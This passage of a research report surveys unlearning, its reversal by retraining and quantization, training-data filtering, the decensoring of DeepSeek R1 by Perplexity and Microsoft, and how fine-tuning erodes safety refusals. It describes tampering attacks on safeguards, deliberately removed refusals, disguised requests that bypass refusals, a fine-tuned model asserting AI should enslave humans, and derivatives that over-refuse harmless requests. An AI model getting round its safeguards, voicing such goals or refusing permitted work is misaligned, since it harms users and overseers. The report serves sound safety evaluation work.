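The facts about the same authors averaged 0.23 against the test questions, and the questions about different authors averaged 0.45. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining on the facts restored none of the names, however long it continued. Retraining on the questions restored names within a few updates. This is probably because unlearning had mainly trained the model not to complete a particular kind of sentence, and retraining on sentences of that kind reversed that training.

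This suggests that paraphrasing the forget set in many different ways before unlearning it could help, and doing so needs no original training data. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing reduced relearning, made forgetting faster and did less damage to the rest of the model. The result fits a theory of fine-tuning in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), which predicts that later training will more easily reverse a behaviour learned from less varied data.

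Unrelated text doesn't always restore knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), irrelevant examples restored none of what models had known about hazardous subjects, while a small number of examples related to the forget set restored all of it. Examples from biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. These results may differ from those on TOFU because TOFU's facts follow a few templates, whereas models pick up hazardous knowledge from varied text. Most of the hospital's leaflets would then be fairly safe to train on, though the ones about infection control are close to the subject it removed.

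### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. It can bring removed knowledge back even though it involves no new text. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn news articles and Harry Potter books that they had learned in earlier fine-tuning. With unlearning methods that also protected general usefulness, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the target knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after quantization to 4 bits.

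The table shows how closely a model's continuations matched the original text of the books, where 100 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| NPO with training on a retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on a retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

The explanation is simple arithmetic. Quantization to N bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of

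Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

If the largest weight in a group is 200, Δ is 25 at 4 bits, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to zero. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to zero and the change disappears. At 8 bits, Δ is about 1.56, and the two weights round to about 3.1 and 4.7, which preserves most of the difference. *QUAIL* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of probability. At 4 bits, a weight that starts at a random place between two rounding boundaries and moves by 2 has only an 8 per cent chance (2 in 25) of crossing one.

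Unlearning methods deliberately make small changes because large ones damage the model. Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, restricted to the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. For NPO with a retain set, this reduced the match at 4 bits from 66.0 to zero, but the score for related knowledge that the model should have kept fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, the same approach cut a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization. If the hospital plans to compress its model, it should test the compressed file, since results for the full-precision version may not carry over.

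### Why later training reverses the change

Small weight changes may also help explain relearning. Siddiqui (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helped predict how well a model resisted relearning. An unlearned model that is still close to the original needs only a small change to return to it. But distance alone doesn't explain why training on something other than the removed knowledge would move the weights back toward the original.

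Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested whether erased knowledge returns in networks small enough to interpret. They trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and treated each clause as a piece of knowledge. After erasing one clause, they trained the network only on the others. When they had erased the clause with gradient ascent, it returned in 46 per cent of runs within 60 passes through the data. When they had instead subtracted the weight changes made by learning the clause, it returned in 83 per cent.

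Kodama and colleagues then compared the direction of recovery with the direction of the original erasure. Nearly all of the weights' movement during later training was parallel to the erasure, whereas random drift would have been mostly in other directions. They take this as evidence that clauses share features, so that training on one clause restores features another needs. The erased clause never returned in networks with differently organised weights, which were trained from scratch to imitate the original on the remaining clauses. The experiment distinguishes random drift from a directed reversal, though language models are far more complicated than the networks it tested.

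Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose a similar explanation for Llama-3.1-8B. A few directions account for most of the variation in its activations on the forget set, because many different texts use them. Xiao and colleagues call these the dominant components. They found that unlearning mostly changes these directions and that retraining often reverses over 90 per cent of the change. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction k that T steps reverse is about

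1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose cσₖ² is 0.5 for a dominant direction and 0.005 for a minor one. After ten steps, retraining has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first and only 5 per cent along the second.

### The most durable removals so far

Xiao and colleagues therefore try to keep unlearning out of the dominant directions. Their method, MCU (minor component unlearning), removes those directions from the activations before calculating the loss. It worked best when combined with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original values, and CIR removes dominant directions from the training updates. The table shows accuracy on held-back questions before and after retraining on the other 80 per cent of the forget set. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

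| Accuracy (%) | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | MMLU after cybersecurity removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.7 |

These results are encouraging for a modifier, because the retain data came from a public collection of web text. However, MCU does little by itself. Adding it to plain RMU lowered the retrained cybersecurity score only from 54.6 to 53.9. The result also depends on how many directions the method removes. With two instead of eight, the retrained biology score was 36.7, worse than without MCU. The hospital would have to run its own relearning test to choose the number of directions, and a separate test for quantization,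 which Xiao and colleagues did not try.

Outside tests of defences against tampering are also worth waiting for. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of each to find the most damaging settings. They counted only results in which a model lost at most 10 per cent of its score on a general-knowledge test. Every model, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defences, had a worst result above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

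*TamperBench* measured whether models still refused harmful requests, so its scores don't show how well removed knowledge stays removed. A model can comply with a request without knowing the answer. But the results do give reason not to trust a defence that only its inventors have attacked.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

The original developer can instead avoid teaching the model the hazardous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their simpler filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. A gentler version also used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore harmless documents that the list had caught. Filtering took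 less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to teach the models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Circuit-Breaking, one of those safeguards, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. It quickly failed even when the later training used only Wikipedia articles, whereas the same training did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. Unrelated text also undid a safeguard in *Beyond Forgetting*, though with small samples and far less training.

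Filtering has limits of its own:

- A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit-Breaking reduced this, but no model withstood supplied text combined with further training.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge. It doesn't reliably prevent tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact.
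- The models were small, had no instruction training, and answered multiple-choice and fill-in questions about a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps could run 10,000 without much more difficulty. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The first limit matters most for the hospital, because if its website attaches search results to each question, a filtered model could still repeat dangerous information from them.

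Filtering also requires the developer to decide in advance which knowledge no user should have. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a design called NULLs that postpones this decision. In each feed-forward layer, some neurons are shared and active for every document. Others, called sinks, form a large pool from which each source uses its own small selection. During training, the shared neurons receive conflicting updates from all the other sources, so a fact found in only one source is stored first in that source's sinks. Facts that recur across sources build up in the shared neurons. A source can later be removed by switching off its sinks, with no further training and no retain set.

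Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts found only in that article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much like retraining without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, removal by switching off sinks resisted retraining, which reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

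A modifier could use such a model without seeing its training data, but would need to know how the developer had labelled the sources. Switching off a source leaves its knowledge in the model file, so a hospital that wanted to publish its version would have to set the source's sink neurons to zero permanently. That could affect other articles, because each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sink neurons in a layer, and some are shared. Zeroing one article's sink neurons would disable about 1 per cent of any other article's, but zeroing those of 100 articles would disable about 72 per cent of all the sink neurons in the layer. Removing a subject such as enhanced pathogens would therefore work much better if the developer had grouped all the relevant documents into one source before training.

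## Can fine-tuning undo another developer's choices about what a model says?

A model can have knowledge that its developer trained it not to share, which can be a problem for others who adopt the model. The best-studied case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. Perplexity and Microsoft each retrained it that year without its training data.

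R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, it tends to skip the reasoning and give a stock reply. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 answered this way but three American models did not treat as harmful. In 97.3 per cent of cases, the stock reply praised China or stated the official position, for example that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. Only 2.7 per cent were open refusals, so a test that counts refusals would miss nearly all of the stock replies. R1 still summarised and translated texts on the same subjects, which suggests that the behaviour is tied to direct questions.

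### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, an American search company, called its version R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and the company built a multilingual classifier to recognise text about them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* adds that the classifier picked out 40,000 user prompts in several languages. Perplexity paired these with factual answers and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. It didn't need DeepSeek's data, but it did need a large supply of real questions, which an organisation such as a hospital usually lacks.

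Perplexity tested R1 1776 on over 1,000 multilingual examples, according to the model's Hugging Face page. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also ran maths and reasoning benchmarks and concluded that the retraining had "no impact" on core reasoning.

Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's own service and got no refusals or stock replies. For 600 of the questions, they compared its answers with those they had managed to get from the original R1. One language model, acting as a judge, rated the original more factual in 58 per cent of cases, and another did so in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. According to the judge,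 he was not a student leader and had only signed the manifesto. The margins are uncertain because the judges were language models, but the example shows how a model can learn to answer a kind of question without having the facts.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft used more data and also wanted R1 to refuse harmful requests more often. Its Azure model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, lists 110,000 safety examples from the public Tulu 3 collection and about 350,000 multilingual examples that Microsoft developed on topics with reported biases. R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. The card doesn't explain how Microsoft got useful answers to the second set from a model that dodges such questions.

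Microsoft wrote a test of 3,300 prompts on the blocked topics in 11 languages. It measured safety with 320 queries from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran R1 1776 through the same tests.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered (%) | 30.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| How well the replies addressed the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
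| HarmBench queries that drew harmful output (%) | 44.1 | 48.1 | 20.9 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (%) | 86.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths, AIME 2024 (%) | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| School maths in English (%) | 97.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| School maths in Chinese (%) | 88.0 | 79.6 | 90.0 |

MAI-DS-R1 evidently answered 99.3 per cent of the samples, about 69 percentage points more than the 30.7 per cent that the original R1 answered. The card's written summary gives 99.3 per cent as the share "blocked", apparently by mistake. The results give the same figure as the percentage "uncensored", and the Hugging Face copy of Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* defines the measure as the share of blocked prompts that the company unblocked.

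MAI-DS-R1 gave harmful output on less than half as many HarmBench queries as the original DeepSeek-R1. About half of that improvement came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, so the drop for dangerous requests was smaller than the overall drop. R1 1776 did slightly worse than the original, a common side effect of fine-tuning.

R1 1776 also lost 8.4 points on school maths in Chinese, although it lost almost nothing in English. The scores are all multiples of 1/250, so the test probably has 250 problems. If so, the loss is 21 problems, which is more than chance would usually produce. Perplexity's training prompts dealt with subjects censored in China, and many may have been in Chinese, so the training could have disturbed how the model handles Chinese in general. MAI-DS-R1 also had multilingual training but showed no such loss, possibly because R1 wrote the answers it was trained on,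 which kept them close to what the model would have produced anyway. Neither company has tested these explanations, and Microsoft was comparing its own model with a competitor's.

### Refusals in a compressed version

The most awkward result for Perplexity came from its smaller, 70-billion-parameter R1 1776. Perplexity made this model by retraining a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched it for topics it would not discuss. The version with weights rounded to 8 bits refused ten groups of topics, including human rights, Taiwan and the COVID-19 pandemic, while the full-precision version refused none of the ten. This could matter to a hospital with a public website on infection control, which might well get questions about the pandemic.

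A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the full-precision model during development but was serving customers the quantized one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* describes a test by a developer known as xlr8harder, who gave several models 50 requests for text critical of China. R1 1776 refused many of the requests he wrote in Chinese. He suspected that what the models had learned in English did not carry over to other languages. But he ran the test before the quantization problem was fixed, so that problem could also explain the refusals if he used Perplexity's service.

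The finding shows at least that the retrained model was close enough to refusing that rounding its weights could make it refuse. As with unlearning, testing the full-precision model doesn't show how compressed copies behave, and Perplexity's Hugging Face page lists 12 of these for the full-size R1 1776. But Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter model, so their result doesn't establish that the full-size one has the same weakness, or that every method of quantization would expose it. They also looked for refusals, whereas the full-size R1 mostly gives stock replies.

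The cause is unclear as well. Rounding can erase small weight changes, as Zhang and colleagues found with unlearning, but in their experiments 8-bit rounding made almost no difference. It is also uncertain how much DeepSeek's original model censored. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to the 70B version, before Perplexity retrained it, it dodged only 0.15 per cent. Rager and colleagues, however, found that it refused a wide range of politically sensitive topics. They had the model write its own requests about each topic, while most of Naseh and colleagues' questions came from Reddit and Twitter, which may explain some of the difference.

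### Where the behaviour comes from

Whether a slant comes from pretraining or post-training matters to anyone trying to remove it. A slant learned from a huge pretraining corpus might be as hard to remove as other pretrained knowledge, whereas a habit from post-training should be easier to change with further training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven open-weight models, each from a different developer.

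They wrote short stories about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and filled in different pairs of names. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the order of the countries to cancel any preference for the first answer, and kept the 31 stories on which models usually switched sides when the question was reversed. The score is

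log P(answer favouring China) − log P(answer favouring the other country)

so zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The table gives the results in English for the four Chinese-made models.

| Model | Developer | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
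| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Post-training shifted six of the seven model families towards their developer's side, with Yi the exception. Qwen moved from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western models (Mistral, Llama and Gemma) moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Six out of seven could easily happen by chance (p = 0.125), though a test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and when it had to explain itself in a sentence or two before choosing, it picked each side about equally often. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. They tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, dropped DeepSeek's, and left Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and the origins of COVID-19 out of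 their matched stories. They also can't tell which part of post-training caused the shifts, or whether anyone intended them.

Naseh and colleagues gave the same 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretraining with R1, and V3 censored only 13.4 per cent of them. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the models because the questions were chosen for R1's failures on them. On a fresh set of 2,880 questions, however, R1's censorship rate was still above 90 per cent in 86 of 96 categories. This suggests that R1's censorship comes mainly from post-training.

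Very little data may be enough to teach a model this behaviour. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples plus 30 of R1's stock replies about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores changed little. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* explains that Chinese AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they launch. DeepSeek would therefore have had a reason to do something similar on purpose.

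Pretraining still affects what a model says after fine-tuning. Fortune (2026) reports a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence what models write about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Reversing a developer's post-training therefore doesn't make a model neutral. Lin (2026) makes this point about R1 in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, and adds that DeepSeek's official app has its own filters, which don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere.

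### Do models spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a general explanation, based on compression, of why post-training might be easy to undo. With a suitable code, a token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts text well can therefore compress it well. No model of limited size can compress everything perfectly, and the best overall compromise depends mostly on the largest dataset.

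Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂, and someone adds a little new data. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which the model gets worse at compressing each of the original datasets. Ji and colleagues derive a rule that is roughly

|D₁|·Δ₁ ≈ |D₂|·Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger, the new data does about 1,000 times as much damage to the model's fit with the alignment data. Two springs joined end to end behave in the same way, since a pull stretches the weaker one further, and Ji and colleagues call the property elasticity.

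The proof assumes that the frequencies of texts follow a particular long-tailed distribution, and that the model learns from all the datasets together. Developers train models in stages, and Yu and colleagues' unlearning experiments showed that their order can matter a lot.

Ji and colleagues looked for two effects in real models, one of which they call resistance. To test for it, they fine-tuned Llama models on a dataset in three parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when a later copy imitated an earlier one, although the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

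The other, more surprising effect is rebound. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

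The spring formula doesn't obviously predict this, because a larger alignment dataset should act as a stiffer spring and stretch less. Researchers still use the idea. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), for example, uses elasticity to explain why fine-tuning weakens safety.

The retraining of R1 partly fits the theory. If R1's pretraining data contained ordinary accounts of Tiananmen, Perplexity's 40,000 examples pushed the model towards behaviour it would tend to return to anyway. But both companies trained on the kind of answers they wanted, and most theories would predict that this works. A stronger test would be to fine-tune R1 on unrelated text and see whether the stock replies become less common.

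The quantized 70B model fits this explanation less well. The theorem doesn't cover quantization, because rounding adds no new data. If any disturbance sent a model back towards its pretraining, quantization should have made this one behave more like Meta's Llama, which doesn't refuse these topics. Instead, the model moved towards refusals that DeepSeek's training had probably introduced. That training used about 800,000 examples, compared with Perplexity's 40,000, which could make its effects harder to undo. But few of the 800,000 can have been censored replies if Naseh and colleagues' figure of 0.15 per cent is right.

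### Newer models

Recent Chinese models still often fail to comply with requests that involve criticism of China. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of benign requests but only 18 per cent of those involving criticism of China that appears in mainstream Western reporting. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, compliance was 64 percentage points lower on the China-critical requests than on the benign ones. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer, so up to 27.5 of those points may come from a filter that someone with the weights could avoid.

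In July 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released altered versions of two models from this generation, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B. The company's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes removing the weights responsible for the restrictions, followed by a "healing" process to check and preserve accuracy. The altered GLM's score fell from 42 to 38 on TerminalBench and rose from 25.6 to 30.2 on the coding test LiveCodeBench. The altered Qwen lost about three points on each of two benchmarks and scored about the same on most others. The company measured censorship with an internal benchmark, so its results need the kind of outside testing that R1 1776 received.

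Another approach is to train a different model on a Chinese model's output. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence for them, while the new model described the evidence. CTGT compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, but it tested only this pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to carry over. The content of the training text may determine whether it does, since 30 stock replies were enough to pass on the censorship in Naseh and colleagues' experiment. It would therefore be sensible to search the output for such replies before training on it.

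OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page shows that no provider on that marketplace has served the retrained R1 since 12 December 2025. Microsoft now has its own reasoning model, which *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes as built without distilling from other labs' models or relying on "opaque data".

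## Why does ordinary fine-tuning weaken safety, and can it be repaired without the original recipe?

Perplexity's retrained R1 gave harmful output slightly more often than the original, although Perplexity had trained it only to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Harmful data weakened refusals more, but an organisation like the hospital would not deliberately train on it.

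The loss of safety varies widely. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the experiments by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The share of harmful requests the model did not refuse rose from 3 to 87 per cent. This overstates the harm, because they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse. GPT-4 rated the replies at only 2.25 on average on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, up from 1.06. With a suitable learning rate, the same training raised Llama 3 8B's share by only about three percentage points.

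Fine-tuning on the kind of data the hospital has can also weaken safety. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. Its rate of unsafe replies to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, rose from 1.2 to 38.9 per cent. Training the same model to use software tools raised the rate only to 3.5 per cent, and training Llama-3.1-8B on the medical conversations raised its rate from 5.9 to 9.8 per cent. The hospital could not have predicted these differences from the data, so it would have to measure refusals after every round of training.

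### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes how the model begins its replies. Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" nearly always becomes a refusal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, cite earlier work which found that safety training mostly affects these opening tokens. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98 per cent of the time and with an answer 2 per cent of the time. The odds of a refusal are 49 to 1, which gives log odds of about 3.9. Fine-tuning on only helpful answers pushes the model towards opening with an answer. If it shifted the log odds of that choice by 3.9, the model would comply half the time, even if nothing else about it had changed.

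Another explanation is that the weights that produce refusals are also used for other tasks. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze the weights that seemed most important for safety in a Llama-2-7B model and trained the rest on another task. The model's score for unsafe replies to plain harmful requests and three kinds of attack was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10 per cent of the weights frozen, and still 18.4 with half frozen. Refusals evidently depended on weights throughout the model.

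Kim and colleagues then ran harmful prompts with refusals through the model, found the main directions in each layer's inputs, and rewrote the layer's weight matrix in terms of those directions. Freezing 10 per cent of the entries in the rewritten matrices lowered the score to 14.7. This suggests that safety is fairly concentrated after all, but in combinations of weights rather than individual ones. The method has to be in place before fine-tuning starts, so it can't restore refusals that a model has already lost.

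Wang and colleagues tracked the loss while it happened. They trained one copy of a model on harmful examples and subtracted the original weights, which gave them a "danger" direction, V. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from a public dataset called Dolly and calculated at each step t

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

where θ₀ is the original weights and θₜ the current ones, so p is the distance the model has moved in the danger direction. As p rose from 0 to about 6, a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. After that, p grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. A model may therefore seem to tolerate fine-tuning well until shortly before its refusals collapse, which is a reason to save copies during training and test each one.

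The same calculation can screen training data. Wang and colleagues estimate how far one training step on each example would move the weights in the danger direction and in a matching safety direction, then score the example by subtracting the second from the first. The hospital could use these scores to drop its riskiest letters, but it would first have to train the two reference models on public safety datasets.

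A finding by Han and Takahashi, who studied 12 small public models, is in some tension with this account. The weight changes in those models lay almost at right angles to the refusal direction found in the original models' activations, about as random changes would. Both results can be true, because a direction that separates a harmful model from a safe one need not be the direction that governs refusal. If a fine-tuned model's weights have hardly moved along the refusal direction, a modifier can't conclude from this that the model is safe.

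### When narrow bad data spreads

The training data in the cases so far was harmless, but bad examples on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. This problem is called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model's answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

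Researchers at OpenAI reported later that year that a few hundred good examples could restore a model's behaviour. This is encouraging for a modifier, since anyone can collect that many. The repair may work because the model behaved well until recently, much as newly learned facts are easier to unlearn than old ones. The hospital would have trouble noticing the problem, because a test limited to the subject of the training data would miss most of it.

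### An audit of public fine-tunes

Many organisations download models that others have fine-tuned. Han and Takahashi audited 14 small models from Hugging Face: the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and 12 models related to them. They used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks. Their main scores are based on the roughly 40 per cent of prompts they had not used to develop a repair. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote.

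The table shows how some of the models differed from the instruction-tuned version, in points out of 100. A positive number is always an improvement.

| Model | What its maker did | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | pretraining only | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | trained on content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
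| Abliterated | removed refusals on purpose | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| CyberXP_Agent | trained to assess cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | trained on instructions with reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **Average of 8 Llama models** | | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | trained on programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | trained on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
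| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | trained to use tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| **Average of 4 Qwen models** | | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

Some derivatives became less safe and others safer. The Qwen models' most consistent fault was refusing far more harmless requests. The makers' descriptions were a poor guide to safety. A model trained on content-safety data did much worse on safety than one whose maker had tried to remove its refusals. The second model's result is odd enough to raise doubts about the test. Every model received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the differences.

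The Llama average overstates the safety lost through fine-tuning because it includes Llama-3.2-1B, the base model from which the instruction-tuned model was made, which had no refusal behaviour to lose. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 to 3.1 points on harmful requests and from 4.8 to 0.6 points on cyber misuse.

Two more models may not belong in the average either. Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's weights in one middle layer were from those of the instruction-tuned model. The distance was 18.3 per cent for the pretrained model, and the same for Aegis-SFT-DPO and a coding model called code-instruct. For the other five it was between 0.9 and 3.8 per cent. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct most likely started from the pretrained model, in which case neither model ever had the developer's safety training. Across the remaining five models, the average loss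 on harmful requests is only 0.9 points, and refusal of cyber misuse improves by 5.6. Anyone downloading a fine-tune should therefore find out which version its maker started from.

Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models of varied kinds, some deliberately unsafe, so their averages don't estimate how often public fine-tunes lose safety. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten pairs of original and fine-tuned models, of which only Vikhr-Instruct was also in Han and Takahashi's study, using requests disguised to get past refusals. The average rate of harmful replies was 44.5 per cent for the originals and 53.8 per cent for the fine-tunes. The rate rose from 54.2 to 64.7 per cent for a medical version of Llama 3.2 3B, and from 25.2 to 39.9 per cent for a clinical version of Phi-4. Vikhr-Instruct became safer in both studies.

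### Repairs that need little more than published weights

If the hospital has fine-tuned a model and still has the version it downloaded, it can average the two. Farn and colleagues calculate

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_original + λθ_tuned

and choose λ by testing the result on the task, with the best values around 0.5 to 0.6. For the Llama 3 model trained on medical conversations, merging reduced unsafe replies on HEx-PHI from 38.9 to 4.1 per cent. The task score stayed at 0.57, compared with 0.52 before fine-tuning. It only measures how closely the replies resemble reference answers, though, so a wrong dose might barely affect it.

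Merging with λ = 0.5 halves the distance that fine-tuning moved the weights. If safety collapses only after the weights have moved a long way, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, half the distance may be short enough to keep most refusals. Farn and colleagues tested only three models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and only on harmless training data.

Safe LoRA is more selective. It uses the difference between a layer's weights in the instruction-tuned (aligned) model and in the base model,

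V = W_aligned − W_base

as a record of what the developer's post-training changed. From this it builds a projection matrix

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

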